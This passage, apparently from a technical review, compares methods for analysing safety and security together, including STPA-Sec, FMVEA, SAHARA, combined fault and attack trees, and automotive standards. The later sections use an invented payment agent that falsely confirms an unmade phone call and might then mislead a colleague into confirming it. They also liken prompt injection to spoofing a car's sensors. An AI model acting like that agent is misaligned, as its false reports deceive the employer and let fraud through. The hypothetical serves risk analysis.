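They had already analysed the boat with STPA and STPA-Sec in 2018. The losses they considered included collision, fire, sinking, and loss of cargo or information. They examined commands that controlled the boat's position, speed, course and access to its systems, and worked through the combinations of conditions that could make each command unsafe. They then looked for accidental and deliberate causes. In one scenario, someone jams the Wi-Fi connection and a speed command from the shore arrives too late.

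For the new study, they added five security methods to STPA-Sec and looked for threats that it had missed:

| Added method | What it describes | Extra threats | What the threats involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagrams | How data passes between components | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse the system's normal uses | 2 | Data flow and encryption in the communication system |
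| Attack trees | The routes to an attacker's goal | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
| Business process models | The steps in an operation | 1 | A malicious operator installing a keylogger to learn about the boat's movements and cargo |
| A socio-technical modelling language | The goals of people and organisations and the services they exchange | 0 | None |

Data flow diagrams found the most, which is partly why Torkildson and colleagues recommend them. The diagrams are also easy to produce, since analysts can convert each element of the control structure into a component or a data link. Torkildson and colleagues explain that STPA-Sec missed encryption because it can seem relevant only to logging and not to how the boat moves.

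The number of threats found with each method depends partly on how the analysts worded them, so the counts should not be read as scores. Five missing encryptions might count as one threat if the analysts had written "the boat does not encrypt its internal messages". The total number of new threats may also be fewer than nine, because the analysts found problems with encryption using both data flow diagrams and misuse cases, and the paper does not say whether any were the same. They found only one threat with the business process model, but it concerned a dishonest member of staff, whom a diagram of components might easily omit. The results are good evidence that STPA-Sec missed threats on this boat, but they only weakly indicate which method would find the most elsewhere.

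Yu et al. think the ReVolt data flow diagrams may still leave out data unrelated to control, because a diagram converted from a control structure has the same omissions. This seems right about the diagram used to identify the five threats. But in the second part of the study, Torkildson and colleagues added data flows that were not in the control structure, including a 4G link.

That second part asked whether security analysis should come before safety analysis. The authors drew the larger diagram, looked for security threats in it, and only then looked for unsafe control actions. They identified four kinds of communication that needed encryption:

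- messages between the embedded computer and the microcontrollers that connect it to some sensors and actuators
- messages between the remote control and the onboard controllers
- messages between the remote control and the embedded computer, over Wi-Fi or satellite navigation links
- messages from sensors, such as cameras, to the controllers

An attacker who compromised any of these might cause an unsafe control action, so Torkildson and colleagues concluded that analysing security first "identifies more safety risks than the other way around".

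The study does not establish this. The analysts were examining a boat they had already studied, with a more detailed diagram than before. Either advantage, rather than the order, could explain why they found more. They also report links that need protection, but not how many unsafe control actions they found in each order. Security was not entirely first either, because they drew the control structure before the data flow diagram both times.

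A fair test would give two groups of analysts who had never seen the boat the same diagrams and the same amount of time, and change only the order of the analyses. Order might plausibly matter because people who have just spent days thinking about steering and speed may overlook data that affects neither. But drawing the fuller diagram at the start would address that problem whichever analysis came next. Torkildson and colleagues recommend using data flow diagrams both before and after the safety analysis, which is sensible whether or not they are right about order.

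### Who the attacker is

None of these additions describes the attacker. A prompt about tampered feedback is the same whether the attacker is an amateur or an intelligence agency. Howard argues that the STPA family treats security as a "second-class" citizen to safety, and his own method, Security-Enhanced STPA (SE-STPA), includes a model of the adversary.

Analysts using SE-STPA first examine the control actions much as they would in STPA. They then mark the points on the control structure where someone could manipulate the system, write profiles of possible adversaries, and derive further requirements from what each could do. Howard developed the method on two cases. For a smart electricity meter, the adversaries were a fraudulent customer and an insider. For a group of drones, they were nation states, activists, curious individuals and "unintentional adversaries". This last category lets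 analysts include careless people alongside hostile ones, which is useful for mixed pathways.

STPA teams write constraints to prevent unsafe control actions, but STPA does not check that the constraints work or are consistent with each other. Of these variants, only SE-STPA addresses this problem. Howard has analysts model the system in Event-B, a mathematical notation for specifying and verifying systems, and add the requirements to the model. This can reveal contradictions before the system is built. However, it requires expertise in formal methods, which Howard acknowledges as a limitation, and complex requirements are hard to represent.

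Adversary profiles bring back some of the guesswork that Young and Leveson wanted to avoid, because analysts who base requirements on a list of attackers can list the wrong ones. Howard reduces this risk by leaving the profiles until after the control actions, so a missing attacker does not remove the hazards already found. It is still unclear whether the profiles help analysts find more, because Howard tested the method only on his own cases and left a comparison with other co-analysis methods for future work.

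### Tests against an opponent

According to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, a short biography, the US Air Force directed all its new Mission Defense Teams to use a modified version of STPA-Sec as their baseline method of mission analysis. That is a significant endorsement, but the Air Force could have adopted the method without knowing whether it finds more attacks than the alternatives.

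The developers of STPA-Sec announced a formal comparison of the method with real red teams (people who play the attacker to expose a system's weaknesses) that would use traditional techniques such as attack trees. They expected to complete it by spring 2014 but do not appear to have published the results. Yu et al., reviewing uses of STPA-Sec in 2021, mention a gas turbine, a space system, small drones and mining machines, as well as a comparison with another analysis method on car software updates, but no comparison with a red team.

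The nearest substitute is a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026). The system in the wargame is a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer vision model detects intruders. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of STPA-Sec to design attacks. The red team chose the losses it wanted to cause, worked out what any such system would have to do, and looked for ways to make the system do those things badly.

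The two teams agreed on much of the early analysis. They listed the same four losses, although blue put loss of life first and red put loss of sensitive information first. They also identified most of the same hazards, but blue missed that a drone could become uncontrollable. They differed much more over the attacks. Red came up with 21, of which 20 were relevant to blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful.

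Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks. The blue team using it anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks, but no other blue team tried a different method, so it is unclear whether that is a good result. The red team used a related method, which may have made its attacks easier to predict than an outsider's. Not all the outcomes came from practical tests. In one attack, intruders wear patterns designed to confuse the vision model, and the teams could not decide who would win without trying it.

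That attack was one of three aimed at the same unsafe control action, the failure to raise an alert when an unidentified person is present. In another, red disguised its troops as friendly forces, and blue defeated the disguise with visual tags that identified the real ones. In the third, red created ambiguous signals in one place to draw the drones away and approached from another. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded. Red did not need to falsify a command or break into anything, because the drones were designed to leave their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous.

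## Joint tables and trees of faults and attacks

STPA-Sec starts from commands, while other engineers have added attackers to two older methods, the FMEA table and the fault tree. A firm that already has these can extend them instead of starting again. Trees can also show which accidents and attacks cause a loss only in combination.

### Attacks in a failure table

An FMEA table has a row for each failure, with columns for its cause, effect, severity and, where possible, frequency. Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) adds rows for attacks. In these rows, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, replace the failure cause with a vulnerability and the failure mode with a "threat mode", the manner in which security fails. An attack row also needs a threat agent, because a vulnerability does no damage until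 someone exploits it.

Analysts use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist, to look for threat modes. The letters stand for spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

Schmittner and colleagues tried the method on a stand for testing engines. Its measuring devices receive their settings from a local control panel and report their own condition over a mobile phone network. One row of the table reads roughly as follows:

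| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Measuring device |
| Vulnerability | Nothing verifies the device's identity, so someone with physical access can get between it and the control panel |
| Threat mode | The attacker pretends to be the measuring device |
| Threat effect | The attacker intercepts a change of settings |
| System effect | The stand is unreliable and potentially unsafe |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
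| System susceptibility | 4 |
| Threat properties | Insider 4, hacker 3 |
| Attack probability | Insider 8, hacker 7 |

The severity is so high because the stand tilts the engine to test its lubrication in curves. If one device is still running a different measurement at that moment, the engine and the stand could be destroyed.

The attack "probability" is the sum of four scores, each from 1 to 3. Two scores rate how easily an attacker can reach the system and how standard its equipment is. The other two rate the attacker's motivation and capabilities. The insider scores 3 for motivation and 1 for capabilities. The hacker scores 1 for motivation, having no particular interest in this target, and 2 for capabilities.

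Adding the scores lets a strength in one factor offset a weakness in another, even when an attack needs both. This attack requires physical access, which a remote hacker lacks, yet the hacker scores only one point less than the insider. The total also can't be compared with a failure rate. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that they had not calibrated the two against each other, so their table lists faults and attacks together without showing which to fix first.

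FMVEA also considers only one cause at a time, which is a bigger problem for mixed pathways. In another row, the attacker steals the login that the maintenance system uses. Schmittner and colleagues rate this insignificant because it causes no immediate danger, but note that it gives the attacker access to the device and could be a first step towards something worse. They accept that the method may overlook attacks with several stages, and suggest that trees could help.

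### SAHARA and the battery that overcharges

Car makers already carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines HARA with STRIDE to create Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. Analysts first rate the accidental hazards as they would in HARA. They then look for security threats and rate each one by the resources and know-how it requires and how critical its effects would be. These ratings determine the threat's security level. If a threat could violate a safety goal and its criticality is above 2, analysts also pass it on to the safety analysis.

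The hazard, its rating and the safety goal in the illustrative row below come from *Systematic Pattern Approach for Safety and Security Co-engineering in the Automotive Domain* (Amorim, Martin and colleagues, 2017), which analyses the charging of a hybrid car. The threat and its ratings are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car misjudges the state of its battery while charging, and may overcharge it |
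| Safety rating | Severity 3, exposure 4, controllability 2, which gives the second-highest of the four safety grades |
| Safety goal | Estimate the charging status correctly |
| Threat | Someone tampers with the battery readings on the car's internal network |
| Resources | Equipment that can send messages on that network |
| Know-how | The format of the messages |
| Criticality | 3, because an overcharged battery can explode |
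| Next step | Safety analysis |

The safety engineers then have to check whether their safeguards would still work during the attack. Amorim and colleagues chose a separate monitoring channel that puts the system into a safe state when it detects a fault. This would stop the overcharging only if the attacker could not send the monitor the same false readings.

SAHARA brings safety and security specialists into the same discussion, which Johnson and Kelly (2019) consider a clear advantage in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*. But they also point out that the workshops take a lot of time and assume that everyone present is competent to judge. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members may not be able to attend every meeting. Rosenstatter and Olovsson, in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System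 Requirements*, object that SAHARA has no method for turning a security level into requirements. *strideSEA* (2025), which presents a rival approach, makes a similar complaint about security controls.

The criticality filter can miss dangerous threats if analysts rate each one in isolation. Suppose an attacker can switch off the warning that tells the driver about a battery fault. This is only a nuisance while the battery is healthy, so the threat might score 1 and never reach the safety engineers. They would then keep relying on the warning when they analyse accidental overcharging.

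### Cut sets

A tree can represent this kind of combination directly. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, surveyed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together and found that half of them combine fault trees with attack trees. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Both kinds of tree use AND gates, which require everything beneath them to happen, and OR gates, which require at least one thing beneath them to happen. Analysts can put an attack tree under an event in a fault tree to show how someone could cause that fault on purpose, or mix faults and attacks throughout the tree.

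Take an invented tank of gas that bursts if the pressure gets too high and the relief valve stays shut. The pressure gets too high if the regulator breaks or if an intruder in the control system turns it up. The valve stays shut if it sticks or if the intruder commands it to stay shut. So the tree has an AND gate at the top and an OR gate on each side:

*burst = (regulator breaks OR intruder raises pressure) AND (valve sticks OR intruder holds valve shut)*

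Multiplying out the brackets gives four minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the loss, but would not be if any one of the events were prevented.

| Minimal cut set | Type |
|---|---|
| The regulator breaks and the valve sticks | Pure fault |
| The intruder raises the pressure and holds the valve shut | Pure attack |
| The regulator breaks and the intruder holds the valve shut | Mixed |
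| The intruder raises the pressure and the valve sticks | Mixed |

A safety department working alone would find the first of these and a security department the second, but either might miss the third and fourth. The list also helps compare countermeasures. For example, a mechanical valve that takes no commands would rule out the second and third cut sets, leaving only the two in which the valve sticks.

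Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently at an OR gate. Suppose an intruder could get in by one route with probability 0.1 or by another with probability 0.05. A fault tree's OR gate gives the chance that at least one route succeeds, which is 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.145 if they are independent. As Kolb and colleagues explain, an attack tree's OR gate gives the larger number, 0.1, because the attacker is assumed to pick the best route. Anyone who joins the trees has to decide which rule applies, and the attack-tree rule understates the chance of a break-in by an intruder who can try both routes.

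### When the intruder can wait

The AND gate causes more serious trouble. Suppose that the chance of someone breaking into the control system during a year is 0.1, and that the valve is stuck 0.001 of the time, or about nine hours a year. If an intruder raises the pressure at a random moment, the two events are independent and

*P(intrusion and stuck valve) = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001*

At one burst in 10,000 years, this cut set would probably be near the bottom of anyone's list.

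But the rule for events that may depend on each other is

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)*

where *P(B | A)* is the probability of *B* given that *A* has happened. If the intruder can make the valve stick, then *P(B | A)* is close to 1 and the answer is close to 0.1, a thousand times higher than before.

An intruder who can't tamper with the valve may do almost as well by waiting for it to fail. Suppose the nine hours a year come from about three faults of three hours each, occurring at random. An intruder who can see the valve's status and stays hidden for a year has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, since 1 − *e*<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.95. The probability of a burst is then about 0.095.

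Multiplying probabilities also gave the wrong result for the aircraft battery described earlier, because one fault disabled both the battery and the smoke-clearing system. Engineers can sometimes remove that kind of dependence by separating the parts. In the tank example, only the intruder's decision to attack when the valve is stuck connects the valve fault to the intrusion.

Kolb and colleagues discuss a paper on component fault trees, which combine faults and attacks. The trees' developers argued that an attack is very unlikely to do harm if it works only in combination with several rare, independent faults. That is true of an attacker who doesn't know when those faults are present, but it offers little reassurance against one who can monitor the system for months.

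### Order, time and cost

If an intruder causes the fault, an analyst can add that action to the tree, as in "the intruder holds the valve shut". An intruder who waits for the fault to occur is harder to include, because an ordinary tree doesn't represent time.

Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMPs) provide one. They give each basic event a small model that moves between states over time. The valve, for instance, goes from working to stuck at a failure rate *λ* and back at a repair rate *μ*, so in the long run it is stuck for a fraction *λ* / (*λ* + *μ*) of the time. This fraction is the 0.001 in the ordinary tree, but the two rates also determine how often the valve sticks and how long it stays stuck. A valve that sticks once every ten years for 88 hours has the same fraction as one that sticks three times a year for three hours. If the intruder waits for a year, the chance of a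 fault in that time is about 10% with the first valve and 95% with the second, so the probability of a burst is about 0.01 with the first and 0.095 with the second.

An attack step in a BDMP can be idle, under way or successful, and takes a random time to succeed once the attacker has begun. Triggers let one event start another, so the analyst can model an intruder who starts raising the pressure only after the valve sticks. According to Kolb and colleagues, the results include the average time an attack takes to succeed, the probability that it succeeds by a given date, and a list of successful sequences ranked from most to least likely.

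Attack-fault trees also represent order, with a gate that requires its events to happen in sequence. Another gate makes several events follow automatically from one trigger, as when a power cut disables every pump. The main addition in attack-fault trees is a profile of the attacker, including resources and skills. Software then estimates the time, cost and likelihood of attacks and the trade-offs between them, such as how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given budget. These estimates help a defender decide whether a lock that adds a week to the attacker's work is worth buying.

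Both methods still require someone to supply the rates and costs, and the attackers they model can use only the branches that the analyst has drawn. If nobody thought of the intruder reading the valve's status, simulation will not reveal it.

### What the survey found missing

Kolb and colleagues found that none of the 14 approaches had introduced a new construct or measure for how safety and security affect each other. Researchers had mostly merged what already existed. Fault trees and attack trees both assume that their basic events are statistically independent, and combining them does not remove that assumption. If an attack tree is simply attached beneath a fault, the combined tree can show an attack causing that fault, but it has no clear way to make an attack step depend on a fault elsewhere, as the case of the waiting intruder requires.

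Bayesian networks are among the more flexible approaches. They give each event a table of probabilities that depend on other events, so an analyst can specify that the valve is stuck in 95% of successful intrusions. Fault trees and attack trees are special cases of such networks. To use a Bayesian network this way, somebody has to know probabilities like the 95%. Engineers are still working on the same problem in tables. *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026) proposes numerical correlation factors between safety and security for car chips.

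The survey also found no large case studies of joint analysis, although many existed for safety and security separately. No tree in its comparison had more than 24 gates, so the evidence mainly shows that analysts can draw these models. There is little evidence that analysts can use them to find problems in a full-sized plant. Johnson and Kelly think joint trees can help engineers understand an attacker's goals, but warn that analysts may identify the wrong attack paths because the trees handle dependence poorly.

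### A cut set for an AI agent

The invented payment agent described earlier, which paid a fraudster, gives a minimal cut set of three events:

- The manager tells the agent to pay everything in the folder.
- The fraudster's false notice is in the folder.
- The agent ticks the box to confirm a telephone call that nobody made.

The set is mixed, but the labels "fault" and "attack" don't fully describe it, since the agent neither broke down nor meant to rob its employer. FMVEA would also be hard to apply to the third event, because its scores for motivation and capability are designed for human attackers. Schmittner and colleagues leave even computer viruses for later research.

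The events also depend on each other, much as the valve and the intruder do. Suppose that, in tests, the agent ticks the box falsely in one payment out of 1,000. The fault is rare partly because the box appears only when a supplier's account number changes. If that happens in one payment out of 500, the agent ticks the box falsely half the time it appears, and the fraudster's notice makes it appear every time.

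Listing the basic events is harder. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and engineers know from long experience how often each happens. An AI agent combines actions as it works. With 20 possible actions and a task of ten steps, there are 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, not counting what the agent might write in an email or a piece of code. Most are harmless or pointless, but the analyst can't tell in advance which of the rest matter.

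Preventing one event may not break the cut set for long, either, because an agent, unlike a stuck valve, may look for another way to get the same result. If the firm changes the box so that only a human can tick it, an agent still trying to finish by five might tell a junior colleague that someone has made the call and ask them to tick it.

Analysts can shorten the list by recording what goes wrong and leaving the causes for later, as Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017) do for components in *SAFE and Secure*. For the payment agent, a single event could be "the payment system receives a false confirmation". It would cover the ticked box, the misled colleague and causes nobody has thought of. But these causes may need different safeguards, and a probability for the event would have to include the unknown ones.

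## How car makers combine functional safety and cybersecurity

Car makers have the most developed routine for analysing both accidents and attacks on the same product. They do the two analyses separately, then compare the results. Under the functional safety standard ISO 26262, they analyse faults with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the method that SAHARA extends. Under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, they analyse attacks with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A third standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that can occur without a fault or an attacker.

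Automatic emergency braking stops or slows the car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. If it brakes on a motorway with nothing ahead, the driver behind may not be able to stop in time. The cause could be a broken sensor, a hacker or a misleading radar reflection, and a different standard covers each.

### How a HARA rates a fault

Analysts start with the ways a function could go wrong. *SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie et al., 2021) uses eight prompts: "no", "unintended", "too early", "too late", "less", "more", "inverted" and "intermittent". These are similar to STPA's four types of unsafe control action. When an analyst applies "unintended" to braking, for example, the result is a car that brakes for no reason.

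The analysts then pair each malfunction with driving situations, because a sudden stop that could kill someone on a motorway may be harmless in an empty car park. They rate each pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). For collisions, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on AI-enabled driving, suggests estimating it from crash statistics and the change in speed on impact.
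- Exposure runs from 0 to 4 and measures how often the car is in that situation. A 4 means more than 10% of its operating time.
- Controllability runs from 0 to 3 and measures how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. A 3 means that fewer than 90% of them could.

A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If no rating is zero, their sum gives the same level: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A sum below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

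With illustrative ratings, unintended emergency braking might come out like this:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway at 120 km/h with a car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Icy bend at 80 km/h | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Town traffic at 40 km/h | 1 | 4 | 2 | A |

The safety goal, "do not brake without need", has the highest of these levels, D. Designers could lower the severity by limiting how hard and how long the system can brake, but the system would then brake less in a real emergency.

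In a HARA, engineers assume that the malfunction happens and judge how bad that would be, so none of the three ratings measures how likely the fault is. The level then determines how hard engineers must work to keep the malfunction rare. For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Software has no comparable failure rate, so the level instead determines how rigorous its design, review and testing must be.

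### How a TARA rates an attack

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) uses unintended braking to illustrate the early steps of a TARA. The table below adds an attack path based on a headlamp example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020). The impact ratings are illustrative.

| Step | Unintended emergency braking |
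|---|---|
| Asset | The messages that control the brakes |
| Property to protect | Integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or forged the messages |
| Damage scenario | The car brakes fully at high speed and another vehicle hits it |
| Threat scenario | Someone sends forged messages to the brake controller |
| Impact | Safety severe, financial major, operational major, privacy negligible |
| Attack path | The attacker takes over the navigation unit through its mobile phone connection and sends forged messages, which the car's gateway passes on to the brakes |

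Every TARA rates damage in these four categories, so it also covers harms that a HARA leaves out, such as someone tracking the driver. The safety rating must come from ISO 26262. A severity of 3 in the HARA, for example, becomes "severe" in the TARA.

Next, analysts rate attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack. One way is to score the effort it requires on five factors and add up the scores. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list the possible scores, and the last two columns apply them to an invented attack on the brakes, before and after someone publishes a working method:

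| Factor | Range | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–19 | 19 (over six months) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0–11 | 7 (internal to the company) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | 0 (unlimited remote access) | 0 (unlimited remote access) |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
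| Total | | 36 | 4 |

In ISO/SAE 21434's example scale, a total of 25 or more means very low feasibility and 13 or less means high. Analysts combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard lets each firm choose how to do this, but gives an example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
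| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Publication therefore raises the safety risk of the braking attack from 2 to 5, although the car has not changed. The integrity level in the HARA stays at D.

Analysts must also decide how to score an attack with several steps. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) uses the score of the hardest step. Dantas and colleagues add up the highest score for each factor, even if those scores come from different steps. Suppose one step needs several experts, scoring 8, and another needs several pieces of custom-made equipment, scoring 9. The attack scores 9 under the first rule, which is high feasibility, but 17 under the second, which is medium.

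ISO/SAE 21434 also gives two other example methods for rating feasibility. One considers only how remotely the attacker can work. The other uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for software weaknesses. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point out that both rate every attack requiring physical access as very low, whatever the design of the car. The CVSS formula shows why. It multiplies four factors:

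*E = 8.22 × complexity × vector × privileges × user interaction*

For physical access, the vector factor is 0.2. Even if the other three factors take their easiest values, *E* is 8.22 × 0.77 × 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91. Very low feasibility extends up to 1.05, so every physical attack is rated very low. The five-factor method can give the same attack any of the four ratings, depending on what the analyst assumes about the attacker. A firm could therefore make a physical attack look less serious by switching from the five-factor method to this one.

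### What the two results have in common

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) can describe the same damage scenario, such as a car braking fully on a motorway and being hit from behind, and they rate the injuries on the same scale. Safety engineers can therefore tell security engineers which outcomes matter most, and security engineers can add ways an attacker could cause them.

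The other ratings cannot be compared. Exposure measures the share of driving time spent in a given situation, while feasibility measures the effort an attack takes, so an exposure of 4 is not equivalent to a feasibility of "high". Exposure also means less for attacks, because an attacker can wait until the car is on a motorway with a lorry behind it. Controllability may change too, if the attacker can also switch off the brake lights. It is harder to say whether any scale could cover both faults and attacks.

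*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) gives integrity level C to a headlamp that goes out during night driving. In the earlier paper by Dantas and colleagues, an attack with the same result has a risk value of 4. A firewall could lower the risk value by making the attack harder, but the integrity level would stay at C because losing the headlamp would have the same consequences.

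### Harm with no fault and no attacker

ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers systems that work as designed but have a limitation that some situation exposes. The standard calls such a situation a triggering condition. For example, the radar in an emergency braking system might be unable to distinguish a metal sign from a stopped car. The triggering condition is then a sign on a bend, directly in front of the approaching car.

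The limitation can also be in the specification. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) considers a car that brakes when its remote driver loses the connection. The car does what its designers specified, but another vehicle may run into it.

The safety analysis also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages at the wheel because the car has always braked in time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a failure to detect or mitigate misuse counts as a limitation of the system. The manufacturer therefore can't simply blame the driver. The TARA covers deliberate sabotage.

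ISO 21448 uses parts of the HARA. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), for instance, takes the hazards from the HARA but not the integrity levels. Analysts instead set an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm they will tolerate. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

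Suppose that drivers in some country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. The average distance between collisions is then

*B = 600 billion / 300,000 = 2 million km*

A manufacturer could test the system on the road and count the unintended stops. If these happened once every *B* kilometres on average, the probability of seeing none in *τ* kilometres would be *e*<sup>−*τ*/*B*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *τ* is about three times *B*, so 6 million kilometres without an unintended stop would be good evidence that the system meets the criterion.

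The calculation assumes that the stops are independent and happen at a constant average rate. An attacker who makes a thousand cars brake on the same afternoon violates both assumptions. The required test distance also becomes impractical for rarer harms. If the criterion were one fatal crash in 250 million kilometres, the manufacturer would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a fatal crash. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the distance and found that none could fully replace road testing.

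### The closest match to AI behaviour

ISO 21448 describes the most AI-like problem of the three standards. For example, a neural network in the braking system might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, even though no component has failed and nobody has attacked the car. The network is applying what it learned in training to a situation it was not prepared for.

The payment agent described earlier fits the same pattern. Its hazardous behaviour was confirming a phone call that nobody had made. The triggering condition was a deadline combined with a box it could not honestly tick. The manager's instruction to pay everything in the folder was foreseeable misuse, since busy people often give loose instructions.

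*STEAM & MoSAFE* separates the probability of a dangerous condition from the probability that the system behaves hazardously once the condition arises, and this split also applies to AI agents. For the payment agent, the first factor is how often the box appears, and the second is how often the agent then ticks it falsely. The second factor is the agent's propensity under a stated condition, which testers can measure. *STEAM & MoSAFE* suggests setting an upper limit on this factor, which is sensible for an agent because a fraudster who sends a false notice raises the first factor to 1 but may leave the second unchanged.

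ISO 21448 is designed for triggering conditions that arise by themselves. If a prankster projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the car may brake because of a limitation the ISO 21448 team knows about. The prankster hasn't broken into anything or forged a message, so a TARA that starts from the car's data and electronics could miss the attack. Prompt injection is similar, since the attacker only has to put something misleading where an AI system will read it.

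### Standards for AI in vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers both faults in AI components and harmful errors in their outputs. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional and has less standing than a full standard. ISO reviews each PAS within three years and may turn it into a full standard, as it did with ISO 21448 in 2022.

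ISO/TS 5083, a separate document on automated driving, is a technical specification, which also ranks below a full standard. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft that covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions. It suggests about as much road testing for these as for the best current Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise at all times. But they note that the usual calculation would require more test driving than is feasible for Level 3 cars. The draft's suggestion therefore seems to be based more on what manufacturers can manage than on the acceptance criterion.

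Both documents are about AI that helps drive a car. They may be useful models for a company that deploys office agents, but they do not cover systems that can send emails or write their own code.

### How the teams exchange results

Wolschke and colleagues describe how safety and security teams cross-check their work. After a first version of the TARA, security experts collect the damage scenarios that seem relevant to safety. They then review these with safety experts and compare them with the hazardous events in the HARA.

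Some scenarios in the TARA match scenarios in the HARA. Forged brake messages and a faulty brake controller can both cause the motorway collision, so the security team can use the safety team's more detailed driving situations. Other scenarios have no counterpart in the HARA because they result from a malicious act that no fault would reproduce, but they stay in the TARA.

Wolschke and colleagues' method, SaSeVAL, also uses the results to plan security tests. Testers start from each safety goal and describe attacks that could violate it. They then go through the known threats and look for any that these attacks don't cover. For each one, they must either add an attack or write down why the threat doesn't apply. This is useful because it leaves a record of the threats the team chose not to test.

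There is some evidence that including attackers in a safety analysis reveals new hazards. *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of remotely driven vehicles in a mine. The researchers carried out an ordinary hazard analysis under a machinery safety standard, then repeated it with security threats included and found hazards they had missed the first time. But they were testing their own method on one system, and a second analysis might have found new hazards even without the security threats.

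### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, as eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* (2015) reported. They got in through the infotainment system, which was connected to a mobile phone network, and could control the brakes and steering. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days.

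NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), a form from the US road safety regulator, lists the researchers' demonstration but no complaints, crashes or injuries. FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American company, recalled the vehicles even though it stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) that it had not determined that the vulnerability was a defect under the law. The case showed that a weakness in a radio could justify a safety recall before anyone had exploited it to cause harm.

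The company also said that an attack required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. These are three of the factors that a TARA scores, and together they suggest low feasibility. But the company acknowledged in the same report that a successful attack could give someone remote control. The researchers presumably needed access to a vehicle while they developed the attack, but did not need to touch the Jeep to take it over. A TARA that scored only the development work would have seriously underestimated the danger to other owners.

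On 22 July, before the recall formally began, the mobile phone carrier closed the route used for long-range attacks. Updating the vehicles took much longer. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), about 75% had the remedy by April 2016 and nearly 99% by July 2017. The company posted USB drives to owners so that they could install the update themselves, which was convenient but also taught drivers to trust a USB drive that arrives by post.

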